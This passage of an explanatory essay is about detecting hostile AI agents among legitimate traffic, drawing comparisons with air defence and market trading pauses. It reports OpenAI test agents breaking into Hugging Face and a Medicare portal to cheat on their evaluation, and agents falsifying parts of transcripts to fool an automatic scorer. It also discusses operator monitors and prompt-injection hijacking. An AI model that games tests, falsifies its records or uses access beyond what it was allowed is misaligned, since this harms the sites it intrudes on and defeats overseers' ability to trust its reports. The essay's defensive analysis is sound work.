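| Agents' access | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| Victim learned of it | By 16 July, from its own systems | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identified its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |

Services Australia learned of the intrusion from OpenAI, whereas Hugging Face needed OpenAI only to identify who was responsible. If the Medicare agent's requests had carried a cryptographic signature, Services Australia could have used it to find out whom to call, but only if it had noticed the intrusion. The longest delays were inside OpenAI, which took 54 days to document the access and another 29 to report it.

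### Would the operator's name have helped?

OpenAI's name would not have marked either set of agents as a threat. If OpenAI ran 30% of legitimate agent sessions and 30% of hostile ones, learning that a session came from OpenAI would not change the odds that it was an attack. A site might even have trusted the agents more, because OpenAI was a well-known company and, in Hugging Face's case, a customer.

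Knowing each agent's operator and kind of task would not have been enough to identify the attackers either. OpenAI's tests had launched tens of thousands of agents that shared both, and only about 700 of them, a few per cent, attacked Hugging Face. To tell them apart, a site would have needed to know what each agent was doing.

A label that identified an agent as part of an isolated test would have been much stronger evidence, since such an agent had no legitimate reason to be on Hugging Face's servers. But the agents were working from someone else's machine with other people's credentials, so the label would probably never have reached Hugging Face. The Medicare agent was doing research on the web, and labelling it a research agent would have made it look harmless.

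The operator's purpose is also poor evidence. Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, while Wijk and colleagues, who investigated independently, thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked. The second account is more convincing because the investigators had access to the agents' reasoning. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test and had no quarrel with Hugging Face, but they still broke into its systems.

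Schneier, a security expert, thought there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The agents would have acted the same way, so a defender who relied on the operator's nationality or reputation could easily excuse one attack and overreact to another.

As with Comet, identification would have been more useful after the victim had found the problem. If Hugging Face had known on 13 July that the agents belonged to OpenAI, it could have asked OpenAI to shut them all down, which no other company could do. Blocking individual accounts and machines could stop only the agents using them.

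### Monitoring by the operator

An operator has evidence that isn't available to a website, including the task it gave an agent and a record of the agent's reasoning. But the operator still has a base-rate problem, because most agents are legitimate. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 runs would produce 10,000 false alarms in a review of a billion runs.

OpenAI tested an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks an agent's risky actions before the agent takes them, on runs from the incident. It reported that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in those runs. This is encouraging evidence about the hit rate, but like a Patriot test with only enemy targets, it does not measure false positives, which matter to customers who run the reviewer all day.

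The records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts to try to fool the automatic scorer. OpenAI said that none of the attempts it had observed changed the logs its graders and monitors saw. An operator should therefore keep its records where its agents cannot alter them.

Faster monitoring seems to shorten the delay. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watched its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet use. He said this had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government within 48 hours about an agent's improper access to another site, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). That compares with 83 days for the Medicare portal, although it is unclear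 from the article whether the 48 hours ran from the access or from its discovery.

At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had checked hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Both companies were describing their own conduct, and Orr's finding covered only Australian sites.

In November the Australian government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review and said it would require AI companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. Kwon's company had said it would support such a requirement. Infobae noted that the announcement set no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model was out of control.

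If companies must report every suspicious run, the government could receive thousands of false alarms for each real intrusion. A duty to report only confirmed access to someone else's system would produce far fewer reports, and would still have covered the Medicare case from the day OpenAI documented it. The government also needs a faster way to receive reports, because after OpenAI's email arrived, the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

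## Is a network full of AI agents like crowded airspace?

Air-defence crews and website operators must both find a few attackers among mostly legitimate traffic and act before they are certain. The biggest difference is that a website can pause an agent to check it, but a crew cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air.

| | Crowded airspace | Network full of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of threats | Usually tiny | Usually tiny |
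| Disguise | A fighter can follow an airway and send a civil code | An attacker can run the same software as a customer |
| Copies | Each aircraft is a separate machine | One program can run as thousands of agents |
| Time to decide | Seconds or minutes | From less than a second to weeks |
| Proof of identity | Airliners carry no encrypted IFF | Operators can sign their agents' requests |
| Mildest response | A radio call | A short hold or an extra check |
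| Result of the worst mistake | Everyone aboard dies | Usually a lost sale or a suspended account, which the site can restore |

### Rare attackers in a fast crowd

The similarities matter most on a public website. On the platform with ten million sessions a day, about 99% of the alarms from a seemingly excellent detector were false. An attacker can also move too fast for a person to intervene. If an agent needs 30 seconds to copy a customer database and an analyst needs five minutes to check an alarm, the site must respond automatically to stop the theft. The designers of the Phalanx gun had the same problem with missiles.

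Agents may be even harder to tell apart than aircraft because, unlike a fighter, an agent can be copied a thousand times in a minute. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that there is no dependable way to pick out one agent among thousands of structurally identical ones. Criminals could use swarms of clones to manipulate markets or escape a bad reputation.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, argues that people will have to identify AI agents before they can govern them. It predicts that harm from agents will increase sharply as more people use them, partly because criminals will use them for fraud.

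These are good reasons to think that finding attackers on a public network is about as hard as finding them in a busy sky, but we can learn much less from them about how dangerous it is to act on a doubtful alarm.

### A hold instead of a shot

A website's operators can correct most of their mistakes by restoring a blocked session, refunding a payment or reopening an account. They can therefore act on evidence that would be too weak to justify firing a missile.

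Suppose a site's operator estimates a 1% chance that an agent is hostile, and a missed attack would cost $10,000. The operator could hold the agent for a few minutes or shut down the customer's whole service. If the customer is legitimate, the hold would cost them $1 and the shutdown $5,000. The firing threshold applies to either response once the cost of a wrong shot is replaced with the cost of a mistaken response.

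| Response | Cost if the agent is legitimate | Threshold | Expected cost of a mistake at 1% | Expected loss prevented at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short hold | $1 | 0.01% | $0.99 | $100 |
| Shutdown | $5,000 | 33% | $4,950 | $100 |

The hold is an easy choice and the shutdown would be a serious mistake, although the evidence is the same for both.

A hold also gives the site time to gather more evidence. If the site used that time to run an independent test with a 99% hit rate and a 1% false-positive rate, a second alarm would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to 50%, enough to justify the shutdown. If the test found nothing, the probability would fall to about 0.01%, and the hold would barely be worth continuing. A crew watching an approaching aircraft can also look again, but the aircraft gets closer in the meantime.

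Networks can also demand better credentials than an airliner carries. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for identifying agents, describes access tokens that, like Web Bot Auth signatures, a thief can't use without the private key. A site can require such a token from every agent, whereas navies can't make all airliners carry encrypted military IFF.

### When a short hold stops being cheap

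The calculation assumes that the hold is short, affects one ordinary customer and stops the attack. Each assumption can fail, as some hypothetical cases show.

A detector can make many mistakes at once. Suppose an update changes how a popular agent clicks, and a site's detector wrongly holds a million sessions. If the site can check 10,000 an hour, the last customer will wait 100 hours and the average customer about 50. If waiting costs $1 a minute, the average mistaken hold costs $3,000, and the chance of hostility needed to justify a hold rises to 23%. A 1% chance would no longer be enough. The site could avoid long waits by releasing agents automatically after a set time, but then an attacker could wait for release too.

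If a hospital's agent is ordering blood for an operation, a delay of a few minutes might do as much harm as a successful attack, in which case the threshold for holding the agent would be 50%. An agent that settles payments for 5,000 shops is also a difficult case, because a hold that costs each shop $1 costs $5,000 in total, as much as the shutdown in the table.

A site could set higher thresholds for such customers, but attackers would then have a good reason to steal their credentials. A safer option would be to give the hospital another way to place an urgent order, such as a phone line to someone who can release the hold.

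Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username may be able to lock out its owner. Attackers could provoke a site into blocking legitimate agents in the same way. If a site responded to abuse from ten accounts by holding all 50,000 customers of the same agent platform, a competitor could open ten accounts and misbehave on purpose. Copenhagen Airport's closure had a similar weakness. The site can limit the damage by holding individual accounts, although this does little against a swarm that can quickly open new ones.

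A hold comes too late if the agent has already copied the data, and it may not stop the attacker's other agents. If an agent has a 1% chance of being hostile, a hold that prevents the entire $10,000 loss has an expected benefit of $100. If the hold prevents only 1% of the loss, the benefit falls to $1, which is about what the hold costs. A short hold is therefore most useful just before an action that the site cannot undo, such as releasing records or sending money abroad.

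### Five seconds in May 2010

Stock and futures exchanges have for years used short holds in trading that is too fast for any person to follow. In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell to more than 9% below the previous day's close before rebounding.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official investigation. Between 2:32 and 2:45, a fund manager's computer program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Few buyers remained. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where the contracts trade, paused trading in them for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover, although the program kept selling until 2:51.

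CME Group (2010) said that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and that this ultimately led to the market's recovery. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. But the timing is consistent with CME's account, and a five-second delay did little harm.

CME also didn't have to identify an attacker before pausing trading. The fund manager was a legitimate customer making a badly timed sale, and the pause applied to everyone. It was more like closing an airspace than deciding whether one radar track is a threat. If money started leaving customers' accounts unusually fast, a site could likewise delay all transfers for a minute before it knew who was responsible.

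### What later trading pauses did

American regulators introduced five-minute pauses in the trading of individual shares in June 2010. A later system, known as limit up-limit down, keeps trades in most large companies' shares within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $25, trades must stay between $23.75 and $26.25. When the best offer to sell falls to the lower limit, or the best bid rises to the upper one, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the order. If they don't, trading stops for five minutes.

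The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counted 97,195 of these 15-second states, of which 10,763 (11.1%) led to a pause. In the rest, the market moved away from the limit without one. This is encouraging for a website that wants to start with a brief hold and extend it only if the suspicion remains, but the count doesn't show how many of the longer pauses were useful.

*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) compares 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq between 2010 and 2014 with similar price movements before the pause rule existed. Pauses tended to interrupt price trends and help traders find a stable new price. But prices were more volatile before a pause and for up to half an hour afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, which made trading more expensive.

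The researchers also found that orders placed during a pause settled quickly around a new price, and concluded that having a pause mattered more than its length. If the same is true of networks, a site could shorten a hold and keep most of its benefit. It may not be, because traders use a pause to reconsider their orders, whereas a site needs the time to finish a check.

Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility* that large, brief price swings were less frequent under limit up-limit down than when individual shares had no market-wide limits. The two periods may have differed in other ways, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

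Some of the early trading pauses were avoidable. When a share had not traded in an opening auction, the system could start the day with a poor reference price. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that pauses fell by more than 75% after regulators changed how the system chose that price. The designers of the Patriot missile system had also caused false alarms by setting a rule badly, but in the stock market officials could count the false alarms, correct the rule and measure the result without anyone having died.

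### How one hold can cause another

On 24 August 2015, a worldwide fall in share prices tested these safeguards together. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half the securities held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, because of rules meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off. An exchange-traded fund owns a collection of securities, and its price should follow theirs. With so many securities not trading, fund prices fell rapidly and set off 1,278 trading halts.

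The price limits then restricted how quickly the funds could rebound, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. On one exchange, auctions intended to restart trading after the halts left many orders unfilled.

The delayed opening can be only part of the explanation, because a fund tracking companies listed on Nasdaq also had extreme price swings. It is still the best evidence that a normally harmless hold can do serious harm when many systems depend on one another. If a site paused an agent that supplied prices to thousands of other agents, those agents might behave unusually and trigger further holds.

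### Rushing to act before the hold

Some economists think that the threat of a trading pause can make one more likely. Investors who fear that trading is about to stop may sell while they can, which pushes prices closer to the level at which it stops. They call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 is the usual warning about circuit breakers. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, writes that China set a market-wide threshold of 5%, but quickly abandoned the system after the market reached that threshold on two of the first four days. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, concluded that the halts delayed the search for a new price and contributed to greater volatility.

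*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model that predicts the magnet effect. It also reports that American futures prices became more volatile as the market approached a halt. This fits the model but doesn't prove it, since prices usually swing more when a market is falling hard.

American stock trading halted for 15 minutes four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, each time because the S&P 500 had fallen 7% below the previous day's close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by the exchanges, a self-regulatory body and industry advisers, concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Research by the WFE, the exchanges' international trade body, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is evidence against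 the magnet effect.

Both bodies had reason to defend the system. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports more mixed results. Volatility and trading costs rose immediately after markets reopened, but investors bought more of the shares that had fallen most. The index still closed more than 7% down on three of the four days. This doesn't prove that the halts failed, because the economic news was bad and a halt cannot make companies more valuable. Hui Chen, an economist who helped develop the magnet-effect model, saw no obvious signs of dysfunction and thought the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

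Overall, the evidence favours short pauses with limits loose enough to tolerate ordinary movement. A website with very sensitive limits might stop customers constantly and teach their agents to rush. Attackers may rush anyway, because if they know a site holds an agent after four suspicious actions, they will try to steal the most valuable data with the first three.

### A closed system and a public website

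Networks differ from one another as much as the open sea differs from a busy airway. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) notes that the participants in a closed system are usually known in advance, but unknown agents may join an open network at any time and claim any skills.

A factory's control system might admit only 40 listed agents. If ten unlisted agents try to connect in a month and half are attackers, an alarm from the 99% test would nearly always be correct. The factory can refuse every unlisted agent until somebody has checked it, and a legitimate supplier that forgot to register will lose little.

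A public shop cannot do this without turning away most new customers. A stock exchange is in between. It deals directly only with its member firms, but those firms trade for millions of other people, so the exchange may know which firm placed an order and still know very little about the person behind it.

This distinction is more useful than a single answer for all networks, but a list of approved agents protects a closed system only from outsiders. It would not have protected OpenAI's research network from the company's own agents. The defender must still judge what approved agents are doing.

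### Giving agents names, entrances and an undo button

Some researchers want to make it easier to tell threats from legitimate traffic on public networks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems that would work outside the agents, much as traffic lights and speed cameras supplement driver training. Three of its proposals address problems like those that air-defence crews had with airliners.

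**Agent identifiers.** Each running copy of an agent would have a unique identifier, which Chan and colleagues compare to an aircraft's tail number. It could be linked to certificates about the agent and, where necessary, to the person or company responsible for it. If an agent split a harmful task among several helpers, the identifier could link them to the original. The signatures Cloudflare checks usually identify only the company behind an agent. With an identifier for each copy, a site could stop one agent without blocking everyone who uses the same product.

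It is harder to assign a unique identifier to an AI agent than to an aircraft. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) notes that several agents may share a device, and that one agent may use several devices at once or move its work between a laptop and the cloud. Designers have to decide whether to treat it as the same agent after such a move, or after its user changes the underlying model.

An agent's behaviour cannot replace its identifier. *AI Identity* points out that an agent may act differently on different occasions even when given the same instructions. Fingerprinting can identify a product, but not which customer's copy of it is visiting.

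A site could give AI agents a separate entrance from the one people use. If malicious text were spreading from agent to agent, the site could close that entrance while people continued to shop. This resembles keeping airliners and fighters in different parts of the sky, so that an aircraft's position is again good evidence of its identity. The site could attract agents to their entrance with simpler pages and higher request limits.

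Chan and colleagues warned that a separate channel for agents might be possible only for a short time, because agents that could use ordinary websites would have less need for it. Agents can now book flights and shop through an ordinary browser, so a separate channel needs to offer them something better. Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta show why developers might hesitate to use one. Shops can also block agents more easily when they use a separate channel.

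**Rollbacks.** A site could keep the ability to undo an agent's actions, just as a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment. Customers could also agree in advance to reverse a deal if an independent monitor found that one side's agent had manipulated the other's.

The flash crash was a large test of this idea. Exchanges cancelled only trades at prices at least 60% away from a reference price, which came to 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. If a share's reference price was $40, an investor who sold at $16 would have got the share back, but one who sold at $17 would not. Any rollback needs a limit like this because the buyer may have acted honestly and already made plans based on the trade.

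CME Group asked for uniform standards set in advance. The Federal Register (2010), the US government's official journal, records the approval of new exchange rules that September. Websites would also benefit from setting standards before an incident, because afterward everyone knows which rule would save them money.

Some actions cannot be undone. A bank can return stolen money, but nobody can make a thief forget a medical record, and a refund does not heal someone injured by a robot. Chan and colleagues also worry that easy rollbacks would make developers and users less careful. They suggest charging for rollbacks through insurance, so that people with unreliable agents pay more.

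### Who would lose access

In any system of approved identities, someone has to decide who may issue them. *OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (2026), a proposal for an open network of agents, says such a network needs rules about who can register agents and which directories can list them. A directory for manufacturing agents, for example, should not automatically list medical ones. These rules would exclude some impostors, but whoever writes them could also use them against competitors.

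The people most likely to lose access are those who run open-source agents on their own computers, small developers who cannot afford certification, and people who need anonymity. Chan and colleagues warn that linking agents to legal identities could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. They suggest that an intermediary could hold a user's identity and reveal it only when necessary, such as during a criminal investigation. This would hide users' identities from the websites they visit, but users would have to trust the intermediary.

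The firing threshold suggests how sites should treat agents without credentials. Suppose that on the platform with ten million sessions a day, 95% of legitimate agents have credentials and none of the 100 attackers do. About 500,000 legitimate sessions would lack credentials, and any session without them would have a 0.02% chance of being hostile. That is high enough to justify a $1 hold or an extra check, but far below the 33% needed for a shutdown. Refusing every agent without credentials would turn away 5,000 customers for each attacker.

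The assumption that attackers have no credentials is also optimistic. If 50 of them obtained credentials, the chance that a given member of the unsigned group is hostile would fall to about 0.01%, and even the short hold would barely do more good than harm.

Certificates can attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, later TrustArc, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. The least trustworthy sites may have had the most to gain from being certified.

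### An attacker with valid credentials

Better identification would not stop an attacker who takes over an approved agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposal for checking agents that work across organisations, covers threats including stolen certificates, malicious insiders, replaced models and prompt injection. The closest parallel is a hijacked airliner, whose registration remains correct after a hijacker takes the controls.

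The proposal would check which AI model and instructions an agent is running. This could reveal that an attacker had secretly replaced either one. It would be less useful against prompt injection, which can work without changing either. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* describes the result as unauthorised action "under apparently legitimate authority".

Asking the agent about itself would not solve the problem. *AgentDID* (2026), another identity proposal, assumes that an attacker can make a compromised agent give false or outdated information about what it is doing. A site would do better to check the agent's actions against the site's own records and ask the user, through a separate channel, to confirm anything unusual.

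The site can also limit what each agent may do. Suppose a customer authorises an agent to spend at most $200 on groceries, and the agent has no access to other accounts or records. An attacker who hijacks it can cause a loss of $200 instead of $10,000. The chance of being hostile that justifies a short hold rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%, and the chance that justifies a shutdown rises from 33% to 96%. The site could still hold an agent with a 1% chance of being hostile, but it would no longer need to hold every unsigned agent over a 0.02% chance.
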